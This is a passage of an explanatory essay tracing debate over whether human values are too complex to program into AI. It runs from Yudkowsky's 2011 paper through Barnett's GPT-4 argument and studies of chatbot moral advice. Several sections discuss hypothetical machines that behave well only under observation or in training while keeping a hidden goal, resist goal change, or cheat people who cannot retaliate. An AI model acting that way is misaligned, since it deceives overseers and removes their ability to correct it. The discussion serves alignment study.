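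Another commenter argued that the claim of simplicity is the one that needs evidence. Only a few of all possible values are simple, and human brains are full of accidental detail, so expecting a simple result is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai replied that at least some of the detail is irrelevant, and that it would take a further argument to show that a substantial part of it matters. Some people's brains make them easily addicted to gambling, for example, but few of them would want a machine to preserve that trait. The rarity of simple values also matters less if reflection leads people toward them, as it might for people who already feel that morality should be simple. People without that feeling might reach different values. One participant observed that he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplification, while Dai would begin by weakening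 his, so the same method could lead them to very different values.

### What survives the objection

The most practical reply to Dai was that even if the right values are simple, nobody knows what they are, so nobody can put them into a machine. A commenter added that utilitarians had made little progress in 60 years towards a theory precise enough to program, and that a little uncertainty about many separate questions makes a mistake likely.

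Suppose a woman is 50% sure that some form of utilitarianism is right, and that five yes-or-no questions separate the possible forms. If she is 80% sure of each answer, and the answers are independent, her chance of picking the right form is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 16%. The five answers add only five bits to the description, so the goal she picks could be very short, but it would still be reckless to give it to a machine that she could never correct.

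Dai suggested that having no intuition about a question might sometimes mean a person does not care about the answer. If the woman is indifferent on two of the five questions, her chance rises to about 26%, which is still poor. He also pointed out that utilitarians had little reason to make their theories precise until recently, so the past 60 years are weak evidence about the next few decades.

This leaves the narrower claim that no simple goal known today is safe to give to an extremely powerful machine. The failures of pleasure, desire satisfaction and the other theories in the 2012 chapter support it, as does the difficulty of defining the words on Frankena's list. The claim doesn't depend on whether reflection would shorten the list.

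Yudkowsky's 2016 wording on the wiki is closer to this narrower claim than his earlier posts were. He counts complexity of value as true if people have no reliable and acceptable way of knowing a simple goal that would achieve enough of what is valuable. The condition covers only goals that state directly what to want, so an instruction such as "find out what people would want on reflection" is not a counterexample. But in the same text he makes a stronger claim, that value has no simple core. Finding out facts does have one, he says, because preferring simple hypotheses and those that fit the evidence can accomplish much of it. That may be why people whose ancestors needed to find fruit could later work out how planets move. Dai's objection still applies to the stronger claim, which concerns what is valuable and not just what people know about it.

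Someone who is confident that the right values are complex can rule out every plan that ends with a programmer writing them down, and will favor something like CEV. Dai thought that someone who takes seriously the possibility that they are simple might instead try to find the right theory over the next few decades and then program it directly. He himself preferred to make progress first on the philosophical question of what it means for a value to be right.

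## How reviewers, AGI researchers and machine ethicists responded

### Review before publication

Referees read the papers submitted to AGI-11, but Springer's page for *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* does not include any of their reviews. It is unclear whether the referees asked Yudkowsky for a shorter paper or he chose to submit one.

Muehlhauser posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* on LessWrong for feedback, and by 31 March 2012 he had replaced the draft with a preprint. The chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The book includes short commentaries by other researchers after 17 of its 20 chapters. The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú wrote the one on Muehlhauser and Helm, which fills two pages at most. According to MIRI's *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013), people from the institute wrote four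 of the chapters, so outside commentators mattered for the book's balance.

AGI researchers mostly replied elsewhere, in conference papers, a journal article, mailing lists and published conversations.

### Cooperation as a simpler goal

Mark Waser criticized Friendly AI at the same conference where Yudkowsky presented his paper. In the abstract of "Rational Universal Benevolence", Waser complained that Friendly AI relies on a single untested plan, divides the world into "us" and "them", and rejects the value of diversity. He also objected that it needs an algorithm that nobody has found, one for calculating coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He based his own proposal on game theory and evolutionary ethics.

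Waser gave a version of his reasoning on LessWrong in *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, written from the viewpoint of an agent deciding how to behave. The agent reasons that a rational community will punish members who act unethically or do nothing to improve it, even if only by withholding help. It therefore decides to be ethical, because this gets it help, prevents interference and best serves its own goals. Waser argued that designers could build a Friendly AI by turning this reasoning into three goals. He added that cooperation is a stable state that evolution and history keep returning to, whereas nobody who can avoid slavery submits to it.

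Goertzel and Pitt (2012) give an overview of the debate in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They attribute to Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, the view that Friendly AI is essentially inevitable because greater intelligence brings greater cooperation.

Whether cooperation is the better strategy depends on whether the other side can retaliate. Suppose a machine deals with a group of people ten times. It gains 3 each time it cooperates and 5 each time it successfully cheats them. If they can retaliate, they stop cooperating after it first cheats, and it gains only 1 from each later meeting.

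| | Machine always cooperates | Machine cheats |
|---|---|---|
| People can retaliate | 30 | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 |
| People cannot retaliate | 30 | 10 × 5 = 50 |

An agent that reasons as Waser describes will cooperate in the first row and cheat in the second. Fox and Shulman had already made this objection to the hope that intelligence brings benevolence. Waser could answer that other machines would punish the cheater, but those machines might cooperate with one another and still have no reason to protect people, just as humans cooperate on farms where they raise animals for slaughter.

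Waser's remark about slavery raises a different issue. A machine that valued its own freedom would resist having to serve people. But if it wanted people to do well for their own sake, helping them would not be submission. It would not want to lose that wish, just as Gandhi did not want to take the pill.

Waser's goals are also probably no simpler in the sense that matters for complexity of value. An instruction to advance everyone's goals is short, but the machine still has to find out what those goals are, decide who counts as "everyone" and settle conflicts between goals. CEV also has a short instruction that leaves such details for the machine to work out. Waser and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether a machine would respect human wishes out of self-interest than about how complex those wishes are.

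Waser later relied less on self-interest. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, he says that a machine "self" without a good blueprint for its intentions could conceivably threaten humanity's existence. He considers giving it moral emotions that it could change no more than people can change theirs. On this view, safety depends on what designers build in, as Yudkowsky had said.

### Was anyone still proposing simple goals?

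When the AGI-11 papers went online, a commenter on the blog *Accelerating Future* asked whether anyone still seriously thought that trivial goals would make an AGI behave as people want. The commenter called this view "the straw man that EY [Yudkowsky] keeps attacking" and added that even Hibbard had complex goals in mind when he wrote about keeping people happy, though he had not explained this well.

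Hibbard had been objecting to Yudkowsky's account of his work for years. By June 2006 Yudkowsky had circulated a draft on AI and existential risk that used the smile-based proposal of 2001 as an example of failure. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Hibbard (2006) asked him to discuss a 2004 paper instead. Hibbard now rejected the 2001 idea that designers should fix in advance how a machine recognizes people and their emotions. In the 2004 design, the machine learns to recognize happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and the happiness it recognizes is then used as the reward for its actions. As people change, it keeps learning to recognize their happiness.

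Yudkowsky kept the old example because he thought the new design had the same flaw and the 2001 paragraph was much clearer for outside readers. Under the new design, he argued, the machine might fill the world with molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of molecular smiles. He told Hibbard he wanted to warn people with an idea that had passed peer review, and he did not claim to present Hibbard's current thinking. He promised a footnote about the change.

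In a footnote to his 2012 chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says that Hibbard's 2004 paper supersedes the 2001 proposal. But of Hibbard's writing, the AGI-11 paper cites only the 2001 article and a mailing-list message. This was unfair to Hibbard, who had two papers in the same proceedings, because a reader could easily have taken the smile design for his current view.

Hibbard also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was inconsistent, because a machine clever enough to rule the world could surely tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky replied, as he would again at AGI-11, that a machine can tell two things apart and still classify both as good. He added that more computing power would not help, because a machine cannot learn from the new cases it meets which rule its trainers meant. He said this line of thought leads to CEV once someone asks how the trainers would have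 marked the original examples if they had known more.

Hibbard answered that people face the same ambiguity and still understand one another, because they learn to classify things as others do. A machine rewarded for agreeing with the general human consensus would learn this too, and people clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. This is a better answer than Loosemore's main objection, that a clever machine would know what people meant, because Hibbard made agreement with people part of the machine's goal. A powerful machine might still manufacture that agreement, as in Yudkowsky's example of the chirping speakers.

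Hibbard also challenged Yudkowsky to test a more careful goal. The machine should:

1. Classify humans and their emotions as people do, and keep relearning this as people change.
2. Count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
3. Combine people's happiness in a way that gives it no motive simply to increase or reduce their number, for example by averaging.
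4. Give unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrates on those who need help.
5. Model what produces long-term happiness in each person, and how people's interactions affect it.

Suppose three people have happiness levels of 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, an average of 6. A machine that left the dead out of its average could raise it to 8 by killing the unhappiest person. If it counted the dead as 0, killing that person would lower the average to 5.3, so the machine would do better to help them. Yudkowsky dismissed the conditions as rearranging deck chairs.

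These conditions show that the complaint about a straw man was right about Hibbard's later views. They also support the complexity claim, because Hibbard had expanded "make people happy" into a list of conditions, each added to fix a failure he had noticed, and he had no proof that he had found them all. He doubted that anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever, and thought "more likely" was about the best a designer could hope for.

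Other people did propose short definitions of goodness. On the AGI mailing list, Pernar's *Benevolence* offered a universal definition based on natural selection to guide a self-improving AGI, though he also wanted it to honor CEV. Yudkowsky was therefore criticizing a view that some people held, but he chose an example whose author no longer held it.

### Better odds instead of a guarantee

Goertzel and Pitt accepted much of the complexity claim. They wrote that there are reasonably strong arguments that human values are too complex and many-sided for any compact set of formal logical rules to capture. They credited this point to the machine ethicists Wallach and Allen, who had concluded that designers should combine top-down and bottom-up methods.

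Where Goertzel and Pitt differed from the Singularity Institute was in what they thought researchers should do about it. They doubted that anyone could build a provably Friendly AI, for three reasons:

- The proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.
- Somebody would have to define Friendliness formally, and moral philosophers have struggled for a long time to formalize morality.
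- If the proof depended on the machine's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, for which there is no complete and consistent theory.

They thought researchers could make a good outcome significantly more likely than not, even without a proof. Their nine suggestions include teaching ethics to a machine in stages, keeping its early self-improvement slow with people closely involved, and creating a community of AGIs that support one another.

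Goertzel and Pitt explained how the teaching might work in OpenCog, their open-source AGI project. They matched six kinds of memory with six aspects of ethics. For example, memory of past events helps a machine judge a situation by comparing it with earlier ones, while factual memory supports explicit moral reasoning. A human player would teach a game character in a shared virtual world by rewarding or reproaching its choices, explaining the reasons, and behaving well in front of it. The character should learn to share before anyone teaches it abstract ideas of justice. The plan was still far from being put into practice, because the characters' existing motives, such as needs for energy, certainty and company, had not been chosen to make them friendly.

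This bottom-up method has the problem Yudkowsky illustrated with his smiling faces example. A character might learn to share only when a teacher is watching, or learn rules that work only in the game. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that training the same system in many virtual worlds and robot bodies would help it find what the situations have in common. More variety would rule out some accidental lessons, but all the training would still come from situations that people could set up.

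They also recommended giving the machine explicit, fairly stable top-level goals. They thought copying human motivation exactly would be risky, because people with great power and no oversight often abuse that power. They suggested placing each goal in a network of related concepts, so that the concepts would still influence the machine if the goal itself disappeared. An important part of the machine's activity would serve these goals, and the rest could be spontaneous.

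Goertzel had suggested choosing the goals by coherent aggregated volition, an alternative to CEV. It is a method for finding a compact and consistent set of values close to those people now have. Goertzel and Pitt illustrate the difference with Bob Jones, who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply wishes to be nonviolent. Both methods leave out the killing, CEV because of what Bob wishes he were like, and Goertzel's because hardly anyone else wants it and it fits badly with humanity's other values.

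If hatred of Martians were common, CEV could still drop the killing as long as people wished to be nonviolent, while Goertzel's method might keep it. The preference for a compact set is also risky if value is fragile, because a rare but important value might be dropped first. Goertzel and Pitt later preferred the name "coherent blended volition", to make clear that they wanted to combine the essential elements of different views, not average them. The people concerned would have to agree that the blend included enough of what mattered to them, but nobody had specified how much that was.

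Goertzel and Pitt's last suggestion was to develop advanced AGI sooner, before parties with little interest in ethics could rush ahead. They did not expect governments to ban AGI research, since countries would want its benefits and officials could not easily separate it from ordinary AI. As a hypothetical example, a team might have a 60% chance of a good outcome if it built AGI now and an 80% chance if it waited, but only a 20% chance if a careless rival built it first. Waiting would then be better only if the risk of losing the race was below one in three. Someone could fully agree that value is complex and fragile and still side with Goertzel and Pitt because they thought the risk was higher than that.

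### Can a goal be too stupid for a superintelligence?

Muehlhauser published a series of written conversations with AGI researchers. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) begins in January 2012 with points on which the two agreed, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. Goertzel was much less willing to worry about a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips. He considered such a goal stupid and "out of sync with the Cosmos", meaning that a system evolving in close coordination with the rest of the universe would be very unlikely to arrive at it. He said this definition was not precise.

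Goertzel's doubt was more about orthogonality than complexity. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while he was talking about which are likely. His point would not help if somebody deliberately gave a machine a narrow goal and the machine kept it. It also rules out too little, because a system that evolved along with the universe might mainly try to spread, as weeds do, and leave no room for people.

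One LessWrong reader who defended Goertzel thought that a fully self-reflective AI would know that any of its beliefs might be wrong, so it would ask what justified its goal and would not accept "because a human said so" as an answer. Another reader replied, much as Yudkowsky had with his example of Gandhi and the pill, that a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to change its goal. The defender's AI would have to start out uncertain about which goal is correct, as Dewey's value learner does, and its designers would have to say what counts as correct.

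The same defender made a more original objection to fragility, arguing that human morals as people usually describe them overlap a great deal, so a designer could leave out a few or state them inconsistently and still probably get an acceptable result. If the designer left out a wish for variety, for instance, it might follow from the values that remained.

Ordinary text has this kind of overlap, so a reader can recover "friendship" from "frndshp". Nobody can recover a missing digit of a phone number from the other nine, so the phone number analogy is misleading if values are more like text. Overlap also makes a shorter description possible, since anything the rest implies can be left out. So the more human values overlap, as the defender claims they do, the lower their Kolmogorov complexity.

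Overlap protects people only if the machine tries to fill the gaps. Someone reading "frndshp" restores the letters because she wants to know what the writer meant. A machine that maximizes an incomplete list of values isn't trying to complete it, even if it could work out what is missing. The objection therefore has little force when the machine's goal is fixed, but it gives some reason for optimism about a machine that learns what people value, which is what Yudkowsky recommended.

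Muehlhauser also held dialogues with Hibbard and with Pei Wang, the designer of a reasoning system called NARS. Wang has long argued that an AGI's motives depend on its experience as well as its original design, because it may keep pursuing a derived goal after the original reason for it is gone. Similarly, a man who learned to cook to save money may keep cooking after he becomes rich. If AGIs work like this, Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a capable machine to keep the goals it started with. Education could then improve an AGI's motives, but a well-designed AGI could also acquire bad ones through experience.

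### The commentaries on Omohundro and Yudkowsky

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, two of the best-known critics in machine ethics, contributed two commentaries to the Springer book. They wrote together on Steve Omohundro's chapter, and Allen wrote alone on Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence".

Omohundro's chapter addresses a subject close to Muehlhauser and Helm's. He imagines a chess robot that robs people at cash machines to pay for more computing power. If its designers made it dislike going within ten feet of a cash machine, it might rob people from just outside that distance. If they taught it that taking things by force was wrong, it might hire someone else to do it. Omohundro agrees that philosophers have struggled for thousands of years to say what human values are, but he does not think designers have to settle this before building anything. They could first build limited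 systems, with mathematical proofs that these would stay within set bounds, and use them to help with the harder questions. His position is compatible with the complexity and fragility of value, and he disagrees only about how soon anyone needs a full account of human values.

In *The Future of Moral Machines* (December 2011), Allen described machines that follow moral principles, let alone understand them, as a remote prospect. He was also skeptical about the Singularity, the predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence, and pointed out that many people who expect it assume that intelligence is fundamentally computation.

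Allen's commentary responds to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, not to the AGI-11 paper, although Yudkowsky used Hibbard's proposal in both. Allen accepted the chapter's main warnings but thought they gave no practical advice, like telling an investor to buy low and sell high. Yudkowsky had distinguished choosing the wrong goal for a machine from wrongly assuming that the machine will work outside the conditions of its tests. He had also warned against concluding that a powerful intelligence will do something just because it could.

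He had three more specific complaints:

- **Old literature.** Yudkowsky cited nothing published after 2004, though researchers had since proposed quite specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems. Allen wanted to know whether any of them were on the right track.
- **An unexplained leap.** Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhumanly intelligent AI without saying how anyone would get there.
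- **A false picture of engineering.** Yudkowsky described engineers as using rigorous theory to choose a design and then building it. Allen replied that they start from existing designs and improve them through repeated testing.

The chapter's references support the complaint about old literature, probably because the chapter itself is old. It includes the footnote that Yudkowsky promised Hibbard in 2006. The dated references reflect badly on how the institute presented its ideas to machine ethicists, whose field had grown rapidly in the meantime, but they do not affect whether the ideas are right.

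The unexplained leap matters more, because the kind of machine affects the kind of danger. Allen wrote that explicit top-down reasoning and implicit bottom-up learning would probably fail in different ways, and that AI descended from self-driving cars might carry different risks from AI descended from military robots. The fragility argument is about machines that search for the highest-scoring outcome. If engineers reached superhuman intelligence another way, the argument would need a further step to show that the machine would behave like this. Muehlhauser and Helm assumed a machine that searches for the highest-scoring outcome, as Yudkowsky largely did.

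Allen's point about engineering has a similar limit, because repeated testing catches only the failures that appear in tests. Shulman and colleagues had argued in 2009 that a machine's motives might look harmless until its abilities outgrew the testing conditions. Allen's argument is the stronger one if development is gradual enough for engineers to learn from each version about the next, but testing offers much less protection if development includes a sudden jump.

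Allen also asked why an AI that could discover the orbits of the planets using probability theory could not discover how to be "nice" the same way. An AI can check its predictions about orbits against the planets' positions in the sky, but it is much less clear what observations would show that one future is better than another. Learning what people want is closer to astronomy, because people's words and actions are evidence, but designers still have to decide how to treat people's mistakes and which of their wishes should count. The difference between discovering orbits and discovering how to be nice is the core of Yudkowsky's case that good values are harder to obtain than true beliefs, and Allen's question shows that the chapter had not made it clear to an expert reader.

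### Machine ethicists beyond the book

In a survey of AGI risk, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy observed that two separate communities had been studying how machines could make moral decisions. One concentrated on advanced AGI and its risks, while the machine ethics community usually worked on nearer applications of existing AI. A proof that utilitarianism would be catastrophic has little practical use for someone designing a reminder robot. This difference explains part of the muted response, because the two groups could agree about human values and still want to work on different problems.

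Some machine ethicists welcomed the overlap. The philosopher Steve Torrance wrote in 2012 that writers on the singularity perhaps did a service by drawing attention to how intelligent and independent AI might become. He thought this made work in machine ethics on "friendly AI" more urgent, and cited Yudkowsky's texts from 2001 and 2008. Torrance supported the general concern without taking a position on whether human values have a short description.

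In "Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics" (2014), Miles Brundage systematically examined what machine ethics can achieve. He concluded that it might make ethical behavior more likely in some situations but could not guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent, and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society.

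Brundage's argument overlaps with Muehlhauser and Helm's but does not depend on a literal-minded, all-powerful machine. Suppose a hospital robot must choose between respecting a patient's refusal of treatment and saving her life. There may be no answer that everyone accepts, and the robot may have too little time to consider every option and no way to foresee all the consequences. A machine with extrapolated values would face the same problems, so his argument is also a warning about the solution Muehlhauser and Helm preferred. His point about society adds another problem, since a company could use even a perfectly obedient and considerate machine to put its rivals out of business.

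In *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents*, published in a philosophy journal, Boyles (2018) treated whether human values would survive a singularity as a question for machine ethics, and urged philosophers to help answer it. He illustrated the danger by asking whether anyone could explain to pigs why it is acceptable to slaughter them. People may have reasons that satisfy other people, but pigs could not follow them. A far more intelligent machine might similarly have values that humans could not understand or share.

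Boyles, following David Chalmers, compared two routes to human-level AI. Engineers could write programs or train learning systems, or they could extend or simulate human brains. A system based on a human brain would probably start with the values of the person it came from, so nobody would have to specify them, even if the complexity claim is true. Muehlhauser and Helm deliberately left this case out.

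Copying one person would also copy that person's faults, and Goertzel and Pitt worried that someone able to outwit all of humanity might abandon ethical behavior for personal gain. They also pointed out that human empathy has roots in the body and in infancy, so human-like motives might develop differently in a machine. For the other route, Boyles described top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods, but found no firm consensus about which would work. Six years after the Springer chapter, machine ethicists had not agreed on Muehlhauser and Helm's recommendation.

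Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* criticizes much of machine ethics for concentrating on negative results, including results about human values, when most value systems are still too vague for use in a machine. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter fits this description, since it spends far more space rejecting theories than explaining how to extrapolate values. A negative result can be useful if it stops someone from building a dangerous machine, but it gives designers little guidance.

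### How much the papers were cited

Springer's page for *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* showed 21 citations and 3,065 accesses in April 2024, almost 13 years after the conference, or fewer than two citations a year. The count covers the six-page version, so it probably misses citations of the longer paper on the institute's website. It also doesn't show whether the people citing the paper agreed with it.

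Even so, the figure is low for a paper meant to bring the argument to academics, and the replies suggest that many of them learned of Yudkowsky's ideas from other texts. Torrance used work from 2001 and 2008. Goertzel and Pitt wrote a few months after AGI-11 but still cited texts from 2001, 2004 and 2006 for Friendly AI, CEV and provable safety.

In a paper for the 2012 AGI conference, Hibbard already listed Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter among recent work on the ethical design of AI. He remarked that much of this work was "closely reasoned but not mathematical". In his own papers, he tried to provide the mathematics for agents that learn, while the chapter's main evidence came from moral philosophy and psychology.

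## What became of the thesis after 2012

### Bostrom and the value-loading problem

The claims reached a much wider public in 2014 through *Superintelligence*, a best-selling book by Nick Bostrom. He imagines giving short goals to an extremely powerful machine and describes how it might satisfy them in ways its makers would hate. Told to make people smile, the machine paralyzes their faces into permanent grins, and when told not to interfere with their facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom adds that the machine may understand that its makers meant something else but still pursue the goal described in its code.

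Bostrom's argument so far is close to the 2011 paper and the 2012 chapter, but he spends a whole chapter on how to get good values into a machine, which he calls the value-loading problem. He agrees that nobody can write the values out. He thinks people underestimate how hard this task is, as they do with vision, because their brains do the work without their noticing.

Bostrom then compares ways to give a machine human values without writing them out. Designers might reward it for good behavior, let it pick up values from experience as a child does, or give it a simple goal and replace that goal later. In value learning, the machine keeps one fixed goal and uses its intelligence to find out what that goal requires. Yudkowsky had recommended this in outline, but Bostrom's formal account builds on Daniel Dewey's paper from AGI-11. Every method faces the timing problem that Bensinger had raised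 in 2013, since a machine intelligent enough to represent human values may resist a change of goal.

LessWrong readers discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a weekly group, and the post *Superintelligence 20* opened the week on value loading. Yudkowsky (2015) used the same term in the title of *The Value Loading Problem*, his answer to the online magazine Edge's question about machines that think. Bostrom was already looking for fallbacks. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) warned that ideal solutions such as CEV might be very difficult to build. His Hail Mary approach, named after a desperate long pass in American football, is for designers who cannot describe good values. They tell the AI to do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want, hoping that some of them come from civilizations that solved the problem and have values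 like ours.

By 2017, researchers at MIRI were separating two difficulties in the institute's technical agenda. The first, for which they cited Bostrom's book, was that a system clever enough to work out its makers' intentions might not pursue them. They compared it to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives. The second, for which they cited Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, was that the intentions themselves are complex, vague and dependent on context. They thought that writing out intentions in machine-readable form was implausible even for simple tasks, so the machine would have to learn them.

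### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Large language models then learned a great deal about human intentions from text. If someone asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, how to get his mother out of a burning building, the answer would be to call the fire brigade. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's writers should take this as evidence that aligning AI with human values is easier than they had thought.

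Barnett was writing about what MIRI called the value identification problem, which he described as specifying a function that judges outcomes about as an ordinary person would. He did not accuse MIRI's researchers of believing that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. A machine might understand human values without giving anybody such a function, since it could lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 gives its judgments openly, and he thought they were nearly as good as an average person's. He expected that within a few years a programmer could ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer. The programmer would still have to make a powerful machine care about the answer, and Barnett did not claim that anyone had solved that.

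He supported his account of what MIRI used to say with several texts:

- On Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, the page about value identification names complexity of value as "a central foreseen difficulty".
- Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, wrote in a 2016 paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".
- In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

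Barnett also anticipated the reply that a value function has to be much better than human. He pointed to Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump, in which the difficulty is putting all of the wisher's own judgments into the wish. An ordinary brain already contains those judgments, so an ordinary person's judgment seems to be the standard. On his reading, complexity of value shows that a machine must learn values instead of having a programmer type them in, and so it rules out only "extremely naive approaches".

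He guessed that the mistake arose because MIRI's writers expected machines to understand language only just before becoming overwhelmingly powerful, too late for that understanding to help. Bensinger, who by then worked at MIRI, had admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such fluent models so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Another reader thought this remark was about how quickly one ability would follow the other and had nothing to do with aligning AI.

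### What the MIRI writers answered

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. The complexity of wishes matters, he said, because designers must put something equally complex into the machine's preferences, which is harder and more dangerous than putting in a single bit. He said good predictions of human judgments would help only as smooth ball bearings would help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was arguing against.

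Bensinger explained why he expects preferences to be harder to instill than knowledge. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. For example, a model that thinks water boils at 50 degrees will also make mistakes about cooking and engines, so almost any training will push it towards the truth. But a model that is indifferent to people's suffering may predict eclipses and prices as well as one that isn't.

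In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a reader objected that trainers choose which errors to penalize. The reader argued that if half the training examples reward doing the right thing, training penalizes a wrong preference as much as a false belief. Bensinger replied with the example of a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi but believes that pleasing its programmers will help it do so. It would do the right thing in every moral example, so training would not push it to change. The example shows that a machine can behave well in training and still have a bad goal, but not how often training produces such a machine, which is mostly what the two sides disagreed about.

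The intended goal in Bensinger's example was to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. That goal is simple, so the difficulty he describes would remain even if human values had a one-line description. Soares likewise estimated that choosing something worth optimizing was less than a fifth of the whole problem. He said he had often started with the fragility of values because it was the easiest first step for most audiences. His best guess was that designers should specify values indirectly, by pointing at people and what they would want, though they could still get the details wrong. *The Problem*, MIRI's recent introduction to the danger of extinction from AI, also starts with a different topic, the AI companies' stated aim of building machines that can do anything a person can do.

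Barnett asked for a precise prediction of something people could do in moral reasoning that models could not do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the coming models to invent something like CEV. He admitted that this was only an indirect test and that most people would fail it too.

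### How many bits it takes to point at human values

One participant tried to restate the disagreement in terms of information. If values are complex, a machine is very unlikely to acquire them by chance. But once a model like GPT-4 exists, a very short program can refer to roughly the right values by asking the model what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side. In the notation K(V | D), he was claiming that human values V now have a short description because the data D can be a language model.

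A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. The critic is right that a short description is not enough, but the comparison is weak because a stranger on the telephone knows nothing about the machine's plans and could not follow them quickly enough to judge them. Another reader pointed out that neither problem arises if the knowledge of human values is inside the machine that makes the plans.

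A more precise reply was that the length of the pointer to human values matters only relative to the length of pointers to other goals. Suppose a goal becomes half as likely to come out of training with each extra bit needed to point to it. If human values take 30 bits and some unwanted goal takes 20, the unwanted goal is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times more likely. A model that understands the world better might need only 15 bits for human values, but if it needs only 5 for the unwanted goal, the ratio is the same. GPT-4's fluency is therefore good news only if it shortens the pointer to human values by more bits than it shortens the others. The commenter thought that pure prediction seemed substantially easier to point to than human values, but was unsure whether it was also easier to point to than a goal that a machine hides.

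Some of the disagreement was over the meaning of "human values." One reader noticed that Barnett used the term for what people say when asked, while the MIRI writers meant something like the result of CEV. GPT-4 is good evidence about the first but much weaker evidence about the second, since nobody knows what people would want after long reflection and therefore nobody can check a model's answer.

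### What the 2011 and 2012 texts support

Both sides argued mostly from blog posts, talks and papers written at other times. The two academic restatements give each of them something.

| Question | Yudkowsky, 2011 | Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Are human values hard to state? | Yes. Even happiness has no simple boundary. | Yes. Their abstract complains that "it is difficult to specify what we want". |
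| Would a very capable machine fail to understand them? | No. It might tell a molecular smiley face from a person and still count both as good. | Unclear. The Golem Genie "recognizes only precise specifications". |
| Is it hard to make a machine pursue a goal that its makers have stated correctly? | Hardly discussed. A machine with a known goal should keep it. | Hardly discussed, except for doubt that a machine would keep its values while improving itself. |

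The first row favors Barnett. Muehlhauser and Helm present programming an AI "to want what we want" as a proposed solution, then name specification as the obstacle. Nothing in their abstract suggests that most of the work would remain after someone found a good specification. The second row favors Yudkowsky.

The third row explains how both sides could be sincere. In 2011 and 2012 the authors imagined a goal as code that the machine runs, and Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "simply is the code". In that case, writing down the right goal and making the machine pursue it are a single job. With language models they are separate jobs, because a model can describe human values at length while no line of its code specifies what it is trying to achieve. People who remember the single job can honestly describe it either as specifying values or as giving a machine the right preferences.

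The claim that making the machine care was always the main difficulty therefore fits Bensinger's 2013 post and the 2017 agenda better than it fits the two academic papers. Barnett overstates how much GPT-4 weakens the argument of the 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. Its abstract recommends "learning of and inheritance from human values", so Yudkowsky's plan already included machines successfully learning those values. He doubted whether examples from ordinary life would teach a machine to judge the strange cases that a superintelligence would create, and conversations with GPT-4 do not test that.

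### Moral advice from language models

Research on ordinary cases has mostly supported Barnett. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared human and machine moral advice in two studies published in *Scientific Reports*. In the first, 501 Americans rated GPT-3.5's explanations of moral judgments above those written by a representative sample of Americans. In the second, 900 people rated answers to 50 readers' dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

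These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, so a model that writes smoothly and offends nobody will do well. The letters were also about familiar troubles with families, colleagues and money. But Muehlhauser and Helm based their case on how hard it is to say what people want, and a machine whose answers most people find at least as good as a professional philosopher's has overcome much of that difficulty.

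Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found biases in models' moral judgments that matter for Barnett's proposal to use a model as a value function. Their 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but more inclined to do nothing when a rule conflicted with better consequences. In a second experiment, most models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased.

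If a woman asks a chatbot whether she should tell her sister about an affair, it may answer no, and if she asks whether she should keep quiet, it may answer no again. A programmer who used these answers to score the two outcomes would rank each below the other. The researchers traced such biases to the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so the raw model probably had the knowledge and the later training distorted its use. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

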